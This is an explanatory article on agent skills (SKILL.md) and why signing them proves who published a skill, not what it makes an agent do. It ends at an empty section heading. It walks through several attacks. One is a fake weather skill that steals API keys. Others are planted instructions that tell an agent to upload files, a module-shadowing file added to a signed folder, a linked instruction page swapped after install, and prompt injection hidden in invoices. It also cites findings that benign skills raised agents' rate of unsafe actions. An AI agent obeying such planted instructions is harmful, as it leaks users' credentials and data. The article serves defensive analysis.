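# Signed agent skills: why a signature proves who published a skill and not what it will do

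## What agent skills are and why people want them signed

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. It can read and write files, run commands and contact websites, and developers call each of these actions a tool call. People write skills to supply what the model lacks, such as how one company lays out its invoices or the steps for filling in a PDF form, and they share them much as programmers share code.

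Since early 2026, some people who share and install skills have asked for digital signatures on them. A digital signature is a value that a publisher computes from the skill's files with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check which key signed the files and whether they have changed since. A user installing a stranger's skill usually also wants to know what the agent will do after reading it.

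### The SKILL.md file and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. Only one file is compulsory, a plain text file named SKILL.md. It opens with a short header, the frontmatter, which must contain a name and a description. The Agent Skills specification limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024. An author may add a licence, a note on the software the skill needs, free-form metadata, and a field called allowed-tools that lists the tools the skill may use. No field in that list is reserved for a signature. Below the header come the instructions, in ordinary prose. A small skill for weather forecasts could look like this:

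```
---
name: weather
description: Fetch and summarise a forecast. Use when the
  user asks about the weather.
---
1. Work out which place the user means. Ask if it is unclear.
2. Run scripts/forecast.py with the name of the place.
3. Summarise the next three days in plain words.
```

The agent takes in a skill by stages:

1. When it starts up, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that the model receives ahead of anything the user types.
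2. When a request comes in, the model compares it with the descriptions. If one looks relevant, the agent reads the whole of that SKILL.md into the context window, which is the text the model has before it as it works.
3. If SKILL.md mentions further files, the agent opens the ones it needs. Anthropic's own PDF skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, forms.md, which Claude reads only when there is a form to fill in.
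4. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it. The script's output enters the context window, but its source code need not.

Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure. It lets a user install many skills, each of almost any size, because the model loads only a few lines about each until a task requires more.

The same arrangement creates security problems, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine in detail in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. The model picks a skill by the description its author wrote, and nothing verifies that the skill's instructions match that description. The code of a bundled script stays out of the context window, so the model acts on the script's result without having seen the code. The allowed-tools field is not a dependable remedy, because the specification does not require the software that runs the agent to enforce it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding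 agent, applies the field when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it.

Ordinary mistakes are hard to catch too. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model chooses skills probabilistically and that no compiler or type checker checks that choice. The agent may never load a skill with a vague description, and unclear instructions may lead it to do the wrong thing without any error message.

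### Whose permissions a skill uses

An agent follows a skill's instructions with the access the agent already has, since a skill has no account or permissions of its own. On a personal computer, the agent often has the same access as the user who started it. On a developer's laptop, that can include source code, saved passwords and API keys (strings that let a program use an online service in the key owner's name).

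What a skill can access depends on the software that hosts the agent. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with full local privileges under Claude Code, where isolation from the file system and the network is optional. So not every skill can read everything, but the skill format itself sets no limit on access, and users who have not set one should assume that no limit exists.

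Users also grant a skill more than they agree to when they install it. They agree to a description, and perhaps to the text as it stood that day. In the design that Li and colleagues analyse, they give the skill permission to do anything the agent can do, in every later session. That permission remains even if the skill's contents change, because it attaches to the skill's identity and not to one version of its files.

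### Like a software package, except for the prose

Installing a skill feels like installing a software package. For years, programmers have built software out of packages that strangers wrote, fetching them with one command from a public registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of the marketplace skills.sh, offers a single command that takes the name of a code repository and adds its skills to Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and many other agents.

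Installing other people's skills is convenient, but it exposes users to supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through something they install from others. The attacker may take over a channel that distributes software, or publish a counterfeit of a component people trust, and the victims then install the harmful code themselves. Every supply-chain attack that works against packages has a counterpart for skills, including dishonest authors, stolen publisher accounts, lookalike names and malicious updates.

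Unlike an ordinary package, which needs harmful code to do harm, a skill can do harm through instructions in plain English. Suppose the weather skill above had a fourth step, which was to attach the user's settings file to the forecast request "for diagnostics". The folder would contain no malicious program to find, but the agent would work out the necessary commands and run them, because it is meant to follow the steps in SKILL.md.

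Security researchers discuss this as prompt injection, in which a model receives text as material to work on but follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction. The standard example is a web page with a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to forward the user's mail. The term doesn't quite fit skills, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would obey it, and nothing distinguishes a bad instruction from the good ones around it. Li and colleagues draw a comparison with databases, where programmers prevent a similar kind of attack by sending commands and data through separate channels. A skill has only one channel, so its commands and data arrive together as text.

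Earlier ways of extending a language model placed more limits on the extensions. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, could perform only the operations in a formal list, ran on the provider's own servers, and had to pass a review before publication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect models with outside tools, kept formally defined operations but dropped the compulsory review and allowed tools to run on the user's machine. Agent skills replaced the formal list with prose. They spread because anyone who can describe a procedure can write one. Andrew Qu of Vercel, who built skills.sh, spoke to Anthropic about a marketplace where non-developers wrote some of the most popular entries. But because skills are written in prose, the safeguards that programmers developed for code cover only part of the danger.

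### The marketplaces and the standard

Two public marketplaces come up often in the literature on skill security. One is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes ClawHub's skills as "markdown-driven packages with broad local system access". (Markdown is the light text formatting used in SKILL.md files.) Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who demonstrated a supply-chain attack through the marketplace in January 2026, described it to 404 Media as a mobile app store for agents (*Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*). It had only 286 skills at the end of that month.

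The other, skills.sh, belongs to Vercel, which runs a platform for building and hosting web applications. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced the installation tool on 17 January 2026 as an "npm" for AI skills, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *狂揽2.4万星标* (2026). By July the most popular entry was find-skills, which had 2.3 million installs and helps an agent look for more skills.

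| Collection | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | end of January 2026 | 286 skills |
| skills.sh | about February 2026 | over 69,000 skills, 2 million installs |
| skills.sh | October 2026 | 1 million skills, nearly 280 million installs |
| Public GitHub repositories | July 2026 | 3,797,117 SKILL.md files, 1,877,981 of them distinct |

The February figures come from a Vercel post summarised in Plushcap's *Skills Night*, and the October figures come from a report by Vercel staff. Both are the company's counts of its own marketplace, and the number of installs is not the number of users. The distribution of installs is more informative than the total. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026) reports that the top 375 skills account for 62% of all installs, and that nearly half of all skills have been installed exactly once. A new user can't judge that half by popularity,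 because hardly anyone has used those skills. A compromise of one of the top 375, however, could reach a great many machines.

Marketplaces hold only some of the available skills. The GitHub figures come from Destefanis and colleagues, who searched the code-hosting site's public repositories and regard their total as a lower bound. In their collection, 50.5% of the files were byte-for-byte copies of another file. Developers reuse skills by copying the folder from one repository to another, with no formal review. The researchers picked one file to represent each group of identical files, but did not assume that it was the original. An ordinary user who finds one of those copies is no better able to tell who wrote it.

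Anthropic launched skills for its own products on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December, so that any company's agent could use it. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard, with its name, logo and website, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 platforms support skills, among them ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Angie Jones, a vice-president of the foundation, writes in *Agent Skills* that a steering committee with maintainers from several companies will guide the standard, and she presents neutral governance as the reason for the move.

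Anthropic's proposed roadmap for the standard also includes security guidance for people who write and install skills, so a year after launch, guidance at the level of the standard was still a proposal. Vendors did offer their own advice. In its launch post, Anthropic recommended installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others before use. Its documentation, quoted in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, warns that a malicious skill can direct Claude to act in ways that don't match the skill's stated purpose. OpenClaw's documentation, according to TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?*, advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them first. Relying on trusted sources is reasonable, but it depends on users knowing the source, which they often don't when a skill comes as a copied folder or an upload from an unknown account.

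### The post about an "unsigned binary"

The best-known call for signatures was a thread on Moltbook, a social media site where AI bots post and humans watch (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). An agent with the handle eudaemon_0 posted it in late January 2026 under the title "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". Live in the Future later recorded 7,909 upvotes for it, the highest score on the platform.

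The occasion was a scan by someone using the name Rufio, who ran YARA, a tool that searches files for known patterns, on all 286 skills on ClawHub (then spelled ClawdHub) and found one that posed as a weather skill and stole credentials. Specter (2026) reports in *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* that it read the file where most of these agents keep their API keys and sent the contents to an outside web address. eudaemon_0 calculated that if a tenth of the 1,261 agents then registered on Moltbook installed such a skill, it would compromise 126 of them. The one-tenth rate was an assumption, and Specter reports that the skill was discovered before any widespread damage. One find in 286 is thin evidence of how common malicious skills were, but larger and better documented campaigns followed within weeks.

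The complaint in the title was that ClawHub, unlike npm, had no signatures, so anyone could publish anything. The AI Times lists a second gap, that installed skills ran with the agent's full permissions and no sandbox. The word "binary" is only partly accurate. A binary is a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. Loading SKILL.md can also set off actions on the user's machine, but the file is plain text that anyone can open. According to eudaemon_0, the problem was that most agents install skills without reading the source.

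The post made four proposals:

- **Signed skills.** Moltbook would verify the author's identity, so that users know who published a skill.
- **Chains of vouching.** The post called these isnad chains, after the lists of named transmitters by which Islamic scholars judge reports about the Prophet Muhammad. Each skill would carry a record of who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it.
- **Permission manifests.** Authors would declare which files, network access and API keys a skill needs, and agents would review the declaration before installing.
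- **Community audit.** Agents would run security scans and publish the results for everyone.

All four measures would give a user more information than ClawHub did in January 2026, but calling them all "verification" obscures how much that information differs. If the author of the weather skill had signed it, the signature would have been valid, because the files were exactly the ones the author meant to publish. A chain of vouching would have added the names of other people, whose endorsements are only as reliable as the care they took. The author could have disclosed in a manifest that the skill read the key file, or could have left that out. Only an audit involves somebody examining what is in the folder. A scan of that kind caught the thief, but scanning a file for known patterns is not the same as observing what an agent does with it. The question for each of these measures, and for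 the sandboxes that the post found missing, is whether it gives a user any information about behaviour, meaning the tool calls an agent will make once the skill is loaded and the effects of those calls.

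## How a skill is signed and what a valid signature establishes

Signing was the first of eudaemon_0's four proposals, and at least one large publisher, the chip maker NVIDIA, now does it. NVIDIA signs all 110 skills in its public GitHub catalogue, which covers 24 of its products. It uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as a format for machine-learning models, which, like skills, come as folders of many files. One OMS signature covers a whole folder, so swapping in a file from another release makes the signature invalid.

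A made-up skill, invoice-report, will serve as the example. After signing, its folder looks like this:

```
invoice-report/
|-- SKILL.md
|-- scripts/
|   `-- build_report.py
`-- skill.oms.sig
```

SKILL.md tells the agent to run build_report.py on a folder of invoices, follow a link to the company's online style guide, and format the report to match it. The skill's folder contains the link but not the guide.

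### From folder to signature

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the procedure for models. For a skill it works like this:

1. The signing program hashes every file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, the digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one.
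2. The program lists each file's path next to its digest, puts the list into a standard layout, and hashes the list. That gives one digest for the whole folder.
3. The publisher signs this digest with a private key. The matching public key can't make signatures, so the publisher can give it to anyone.
4. The publisher releases the signature as a separate file next to the others, which is why people call it a detached signature.
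5. The user's verifier hashes the downloaded folder in the same way and checks the result against the signature. It also checks that the public key leads back to a trust anchor, a key or certificate that the user accepted beforehand.

As a formula, the user's check is:

$$d = H\big((p_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (p_n, H(f_n))\big)$$

$$\text{valid} \iff \mathrm{Verify}(k, d, \sigma) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ k \text{ leads back to } T$$

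Here $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the contents of the files on the user's disk and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are their paths. $H$ is the hash function, $d$ the digest of the whole folder, $\sigma$ the signature, $k$ the public key and $T$ the trust anchor. Verify returns 1 only if somebody made $\sigma$ from $d$ with the private key that matches $k$. For invoice-report, $n$ is 2 because the signature file can't be on the list of files being signed.

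According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program that performs the check for OMS first checks the signature on the stored list of digests, then hashes the files again and compares the new digests with the list. The signature file therefore has to hold the list as well as $\sigma$. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the file's layers: a statement containing the list, an envelope that joins the statement to its signature, and an outer bundle with the public key or certificate needed for checking. An attacker can put their own key in such a bundle, so the user has to get $T$ from somewhere else.

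### NVIDIA's check and its place in the release

NVIDIA's trust anchor is a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells users to download the certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills. This is convenient but weakens the check. Someone who took over the repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together. The check would then succeed for users who downloaded all three afterwards, but fail for users who had saved the original certificate.

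In strict mode, the verifier fails a skill if its folder contains any file that the signature doesn't cover. With the option to ignore unsigned files, the check passes as long as every signed file is present and unchanged. NVIDIA prefers strict mode for production releases, unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files. But the commands in the catalogue's instructions and in NVIDIA's blog post about the scheme turn on the option to ignore unsigned files, so anyone who copies them gets the weaker check.

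An attacker can use an extra file to run their own code. When Python runs build_report.py, it looks for imported modules in the script's own folder before the standard library. If the script imports the standard csv module, an attacker can add a file named csv.py to that folder, and Python will run that file instead. The tolerant check still passes because the signed files are unchanged.

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out the company's release procedure, in which signing comes late. The author writes the skill and a set of test tasks. A scanner called SkillSpector looks for risky content, and agents try the tasks with and without the skill. The team fixes the serious findings or records why it accepts them, and fills in a "skill card" that states the owner, licence, purpose and known risks. NVIDIA then signs the folder. The fixes come first because any fix made after signing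 would break the signature.

The signature would still verify if NVIDIA had skipped this review, and users rely on the company's word that it did not. The signature covers every file in the folder, but NVIDIA scans only a subset that leaves out the evaluation files, among others. Its documentation says, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

### Which changes break the signature

Suppose the publisher has signed invoice-report and something then changes.

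| Change | Result of the strict check |
|---|---|
| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in SKILL.md | Fails |
| Someone adds a line to build_report.py that uploads the invoices | Fails |
| Someone deletes or renames the script | Fails |
| Someone points the link in SKILL.md to another page | Fails |
| Someone adds a file to the folder | Fails, but passes in tolerant mode |
| The owner of the style guide rewrites the page behind the link | Passes |
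| An update changes a library that the script loads from elsewhere on the computer | Passes |
| The user switches to another agent or model | Passes |
| Someone copies the whole folder to another marketplace | Passes |

Red Hat shows the deletion case with a signed language model: after removing one configuration file, the verifier reported a signature mismatch.

A signature check fails if the skill folder differs from the signed one, whether someone has corrected a spelling mistake or added an instruction to steal invoices. Liu, Wu and Li (2026) point out in *Per-Component Skill Identity* that this follows from how hash functions are built. Changing one character scrambles the digest, so a digest can't distinguish a harmless edit from an injected instruction. Even a download tool that converts line endings can make the check fail. The publisher also has to sign every new release, however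 small the change.

The changes that pass the signature check are all made outside the folder. The signature covers the address of the style guide, but the agent reads whatever is on that page when it does the work. A publisher who wants the signature to cover the guide has to put a copy in the folder and sign again whenever the guide changes.

### What the user knows after a successful check

A successful check shows that the files are exactly the ones somebody signed and that the signer controlled the private key matching $k$. CoSAI extends the same technique to other claims, such as how a publisher built an artifact or how the artifact scored on a test. In each case the signature identifies who made the claim but doesn't show that the claim is true. CoSAI advises deciding first whose claims to accept, and trusting a signer less after it makes a false one.

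Most users also want to know that the real publisher released this skill and that it is the version they should be running. Several other conditions must be true for them to know this.

A signature check protects only users who know which key or name to expect. Anyone can create a key pair in seconds, copy invoice-report, change the script and sign the result, and that signature will be valid under the copier's key. OMS accepts certificates from an established authority, but as Maruseac and colleagues note, it also accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, which no third party vouches for. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models deal with this by having the user type the expected signer, an IBM email address, into the command. Someone installing a skill by an unknown author has no expected name to type and learns little by confirming a pseudonym.

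The private key also has to stay private, because a thief who obtains it can sign anything in the publisher's name. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers altered the company's software while the company was building it, and SolarWinds then signed the altered program itself. CoSAI gives this attack as its example of leaked keys, but it is better evidence of a different weakness, which is that a genuine signature can cover an attacker's code.

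When a publisher learns that a key has leaked, it needs to revoke the key by announcing that verifiers should stop accepting it. This works only if verifiers check for the announcement. The check that NVIDIA documents takes the skill folder, the signature and the root certificate as inputs, none of which is a current list of revoked keys or withdrawn skills. A user who follows the instructions would therefore have to learn of a revocation some other way. NVIDIA could replace the root certificate, but that would invalidate every signature under the old one, and only for people who downloaded the new one.

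Finally, old signatures stay valid. Suppose version 1 of invoice-report had a bug that exposed customers' bank details, and version 2 fixed it. An attacker who controls a download site can keep serving version 1 with its genuine signature. This is called a replay attack, and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, counts it among the basic moves open to an attacker on the skill supply chain. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes that each signed skill carry a version number that only increases, so that the software that loads skills would refuse version 1 once it had received version 2. That protects existing users, but a new user who has never received version 2 would still accept version 1 unless they had a recent signed statement of which version is current. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends combining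 signatures with pinning, which blocks a compromised update but would also keep a user on version 1.

### Short-lived keys, public logs and build records

Several of these problems come from private keys that someone has to guard for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces them with keys that last for minutes. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how this works for agent cards, the documents with which AI agents introduce themselves to one another. For a skill the steps would be:

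1. The publisher, or an automated job in the publisher's code repository, proves its identity through an existing account, for instance on GitHub.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks that proof and issues a certificate tying a fresh public key to the account. The certificate expires within minutes.
3. The publisher signs the skill.
4. The signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter or remove old ones.
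5. The publisher throws the private key away.

The user then checks the account name instead of a key. In *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), which describes a directory of AI agents, the verifier compares the name in the certificate with the expected publisher and requests proof that the log contains the signature. OMS supports this method, although NVIDIA's instructions use a conventional certificate.

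Because there is no lasting key to steal, attackers target the publisher's account instead. Someone who takes over the publisher's GitHub account can obtain certificates in the publisher's name. A transparency log such as Rekor doesn't prevent this, but it records the attacker's signature publicly, so the publisher can find it. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for signatures they did not make, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool for doing so. If nobody watches the log, it is useful mainly for investigating afterwards. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed an artefact but not which site distributed it.

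Build provenance is a signed record of how an artefact was built. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), its records contain the identity of the build system, the instructions and settings it used, and the digests of the components that went in. Red Hat's version also includes the source repository, the exact revision and the automated workflow. This is valuable for a compiled program because it links a file that people can't read to source code that they can. A skill gains less because a SKILL.md file is already readable. The record is mostly useful for identifying which revision of which repository the folder came from, and so where to look up who changed what.

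Ordinary software packages offer some evidence of how well such records expose attacks. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, from its lead maintainer's compromised account. An upload like that bypasses the project's usual workflow, so it can lack the provenance that earlier releases had. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the rule on real packages and on reconstructed attacks:

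- Of the npm packages that attackers had hit, according to public malware advisories, only 17.5% had any earlier evidence for a malicious release to fall short of.
- The rule flagged 17 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks. In 15 of those cases the attackers could have avoided the flag by adding evidence, using access they already had.
- The rule also blocked 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. In 14 cases the cause was a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

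A stricter rule, which raises an alert whenever the full signing identity changes, did worse. It flagged 75.8% of the packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, largely because the certificate includes the name of the code branch or release tag. Santos-Grueiro also excludes attackers who control the project's automated workflow, since they can publish with all the usual evidence. Missing provenance is therefore a reason to inspect a release more closely, but an attacker may have taken over a project even when its provenance is complete.

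Because the signature is a separate file, other parties can add their own signed statements. In the AGNTCY design, a publisher, an auditor and an evaluator can each sign the same record without rewriting it. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean argues that the publisher's signature should not cover these later statements, because adding a new scan result to a shared file would then invalidate the signature.

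### Attacks that signing stops

Signing works best against tampering between the publisher and the user. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) lists the places where this can happen: mirror sites, company caches, content delivery networks, and the removable drives that carry software into offline networks. Even if a registry protects its accounts well, those protections don't cover a file after it leaves the registry. A plain checksum isn't enough either, because it shows that the content matches a given digest but not who issued the digest. An attacker who replaces the file on a download page can often replace the checksum beside it.

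Registries also have security failures. Intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, in 2013, and its operators had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. A bug found there in 2016 could have let someone replace certain uploaded packages. If authors sign their packages and users verify the signatures, users can detect a replaced package without relying on the registry's investigation. Kalu and Davis concede that signing can be redundant for someone who downloads directly from a well-secured registry.

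Skills often reach users indirectly, such as through copies passed between repositories. If the person copying invoice-report keeps its signature file, a user who finds the folder in a stranger's repository can still confirm that it is the publisher's version. Signing also blocks attackers who have stolen the publisher's marketplace account but not the signing key, and forgers who release a lookalike skill under the publisher's name.

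All of this depends on the user's software refusing unsigned skills. ClawHub didn't require signatures, so a missing one didn't suggest that anything was wrong. Even in its enforcing mode, Red Hat's software for agent cards accepts a card with no signature, though it rejects one whose signature fails. This lets teams adopt signing gradually, but in the meantime an attacker who has altered a signed card can get it accepted by deleting the signature.

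## Why a valid signature leaves the skill's behaviour open

A signature covers a skill's files, but an agent's behaviour depends on much more than those files. Metere argues that a signature shows that some signer endorsed a skill at some point, but not that the skill does what its manifest claims, and complains that most software that runs agents ignores this difference and treats a signed skill from an approved signer as trusted. Metere's company develops agent software that distinguishes signed skills from trusted ones, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but readers can easily check the argument themselves.

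### Behaviour as a function

Let $b$ be what an agent does with a skill loaded:

$$b \sim F(s, m, c, p, w)$$

For the example skill, invoice-report, the five arguments are:

| Argument | For invoice-report | Covered by the signature? |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, the skill's files | SKILL.md and build_report.py | Yes |
| $m$, the model and the software around it | Whichever agent the user runs | No |
| $c$, the rest of the context | The user's request and the other installed skills | No |
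| $p$, the permissions | The folders, network addresses and passwords the agent can reach | No |
| $w$, whatever the agent reads or fetches during the work | The invoices and the online style guide | No |

The sign $\sim$ means that $F$ assigns a probability to each possible behaviour. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same five arguments can lead to different actions on different runs.

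The signature check is a function too:

$$\text{valid} = V(s, \sigma, k, T)$$

The check $V$ takes the skill's files $s$, the signature $\sigma$, the public key $k$ and the trust anchor $T$. It doesn't take $m$, $c$, $p$ or $w$, so a change in any of them can alter what the agent does without changing the result of the check. $V$ also doesn't compute $F$, the agent's behaviour. It compares $s$ with the files that somebody signed, and those files may already have been harmful. The signature on invoice-report is valid in every case below.

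### Harmful files, properly signed

The simplest case is a malicious signer. The publisher of invoice-report adds a line to build_report.py that uploads the invoices to a private server, and then signs the folder. The signature check passes because the files haven't changed since they were signed, and removing the line would make it fail.

A thief who has an honest publisher's signing key, or the account that replaces the key in a scheme like Sigstore's, can release the same line under that publisher's name. Thefts of this kind have already affected software for agents. In November 2025 a self-spreading program compromised a package in the npm namespace of Postman, a maker of developer tools. The package was an MCP server, a program that gives an agent extra tools. According to *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, the malicious code stole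 tokens, which let a program log in on somebody's behalf. A thief can use stolen tokens to carry out further thefts of this kind.

Attackers can sometimes get malicious code signed without stealing the signing key. In the SolarWinds attack, they altered the company's network-monitoring software, Orion, before the company signed it. SolarWinds then offered the altered updates on its own download site. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signatures to between March and May 2020. SolarWinds (2021) confirmed that the malicious code was inserted through a cyberattack on its systems. Microsoft took the valid signature as a sign that the attackers had got into the company's development or distribution pipeline.

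The code in those updates lay dormant for up to two weeks and then fetched commands from the attackers' server. BTW Media reports that fewer than 18,000 customers may have obtained the affected releases. Later estimates are that the attackers went on to break into nine US federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organisations, so most customers who installed the signed file seem to have avoided a further break-in. The outcome for each customer depended on the later commands, which belong to $w$.

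SolarWinds also shows a limit of a good argument for signing. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) writes that signatures look pointless until somebody swaps a file on a mirror or compromises a build server. Signatures do catch a file swapped on a mirror, but they catch tampering on a build server only if it happens after the signing step. Nesbitt also recommends build provenance. Even after a clean build, the signed files are only the ones the publisher meant to release, and the publisher may have been wrong about what they do.

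Suppose build_report.py removes duplicate invoices by comparing their amounts. If two customers owe the same amount, the script drops one of their invoices from the report. The publisher's test data had no such pair, so the publisher signed the skill in good faith.

A skill can make an agent less safe even when a close reading of its text would find nothing wrong. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared how agents handled the same requests with and without benign skills, using five models and three benchmarks. Agents took more actions that violated safety requirements when they had the skills, even skills that experts had curated. This is probably because a good procedure makes an agent more capable in general, including at harmful tasks. The effect was stronger when the skill matched the task and contained step-by-step guidance, which is what a user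 would normally want from a skill. In 24 of 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent broke the safety requirements but failed to complete the harmful task, so a test that looked only at completed harm would have missed those runs.

### A publisher who changes course

A publisher that users have good reason to trust can also release a harmful update. The usual example is postmark-mcp, an npm package from September 2025 that let AI assistants send email through the service Postmark. It was an MCP server, not a skill, but people installed it in much the same way and for similar reasons. The security company Koi found that fifteen versions had worked as described. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. A separate record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

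If the developer had signed all sixteen versions with one key, all sixteen signatures would have been valid. A user who had checked the first fifteen would have got no warning from checking the sixteenth, because the signer hadn't changed.

The dates cast doubt on Koi's account, in which developers had come to trust the package and relied on it every day before it turned harmful. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version two days later, and that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi arrived at its figure of about 300 affected organisations by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The case shows that a harmful update can follow a run of harmless ones, but it is weak evidence that a long good record is worthless.

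Provenance would have helped some users in this case. The code was a copy of Postmark's own with the extra line added. Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. Users who required a signature from Postmark would have refused every version, including the fifteen harmless ones, while those who accepted any valid signature would have installed them all.

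### Linked pages and incoming documents

Even if the files in invoice-report are harmless and stay unchanged, the company's online style guide can change. If the company lets the guide's web address lapse, a stranger can buy it and put up a page that asks for each invoice to be uploaded "for a formatting check". The agent may then follow the new page as readily as the old one.

In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested this with a skill called brand-landingpage, which sent agents to an address AIR controlled for instructions on setting up Google's design tool Stitch. The address led to the real instructions at first. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced them with instructions to download and run a script, which only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR counted about 26,000 agents that ran the script.

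Outsiders could confirm the method but not how widely the skill spread. The Hacker News points out that every figure for its reach comes from AIR, which was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time, and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* makes the same point. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill on GitHub and found its SKILL.md still online in September. The links in it go to stitch-design.ai, whereas Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com. Under its instructions, the agent should treat the linked documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever is missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe observes that an honest author would also write these lines for a tool that was new and changing quickly. If AIR had signed the folder, the signature would have been valid before and after the swap.

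It is harder to say how many skills have the same weakness. SiliconANGLE reports AIR's count of more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. This is again the company's own figure, and it includes every add-on that could be attacked this way, which may be far more than the number that have been.

A signed copy of the style guide in the folder would close that gap, but the publisher can't do the same for the invoices, because they don't exist yet when the publisher signs the skill. A supplier could put a prompt injection in an invoice, and the agent would read it while doing what the skill asks. Metere lists this among the basic attacks on skills.

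### Two harmless skills

Suppose invoice-report saves each finished report in a shared folder, and a second skill, from another publisher, posts whatever appears in that folder to the team's public website. Both skills work as described and both signatures are valid, but an agent with both installed publishes the customers' invoices.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) calls this skill composition risk and places the harm on the path between the two skills. In one of its examples, no data passes along that path. One skill runs a security check and returns a reassuring result, and the agent treats that result as a reason to take a risky step from another skill.

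In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such pairs are. They labelled 1,520 ClawHub skills with the capabilities each seemed to have, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and listed ten combinations that could do harm. One of these is reading files and sending data, which together are enough to leak a document. The invoice-report skill would have this combination by itself, because it reads invoices and opens a web page. Of the skills they collected, 57% had at least one of the ten combinations by themselves. The remaining 651 skills formed 211,575 pairs, and in 22% of those pairs the two skills together had at least one of the combinations.

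Most of those hits were false alarms. The capability labels came from matching patterns in text, so a sentence like "no API keys needed" could count as access to credentials. A human auditor checked a sample of 200 hits and confirmed about 18%, weighted by how common each combination was. If a pair's hits tend to be right or wrong together, that would make roughly 4% of all pairs risky. This figure is rough because there was only one auditor, who saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding. But if it is close to right, a user with a few dozen skills would probably have some risky pairs, and no signature on a single skill could reveal them.

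A risky pair of skills makes a harmful action possible without making it likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking six models to download and run a program, changing only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 with a risky pair, so the risky pair did not make them more willing. However, the test used an explicit request for something dangerous, and accidents like the published invoices can happen without one.

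### The same files with other permissions

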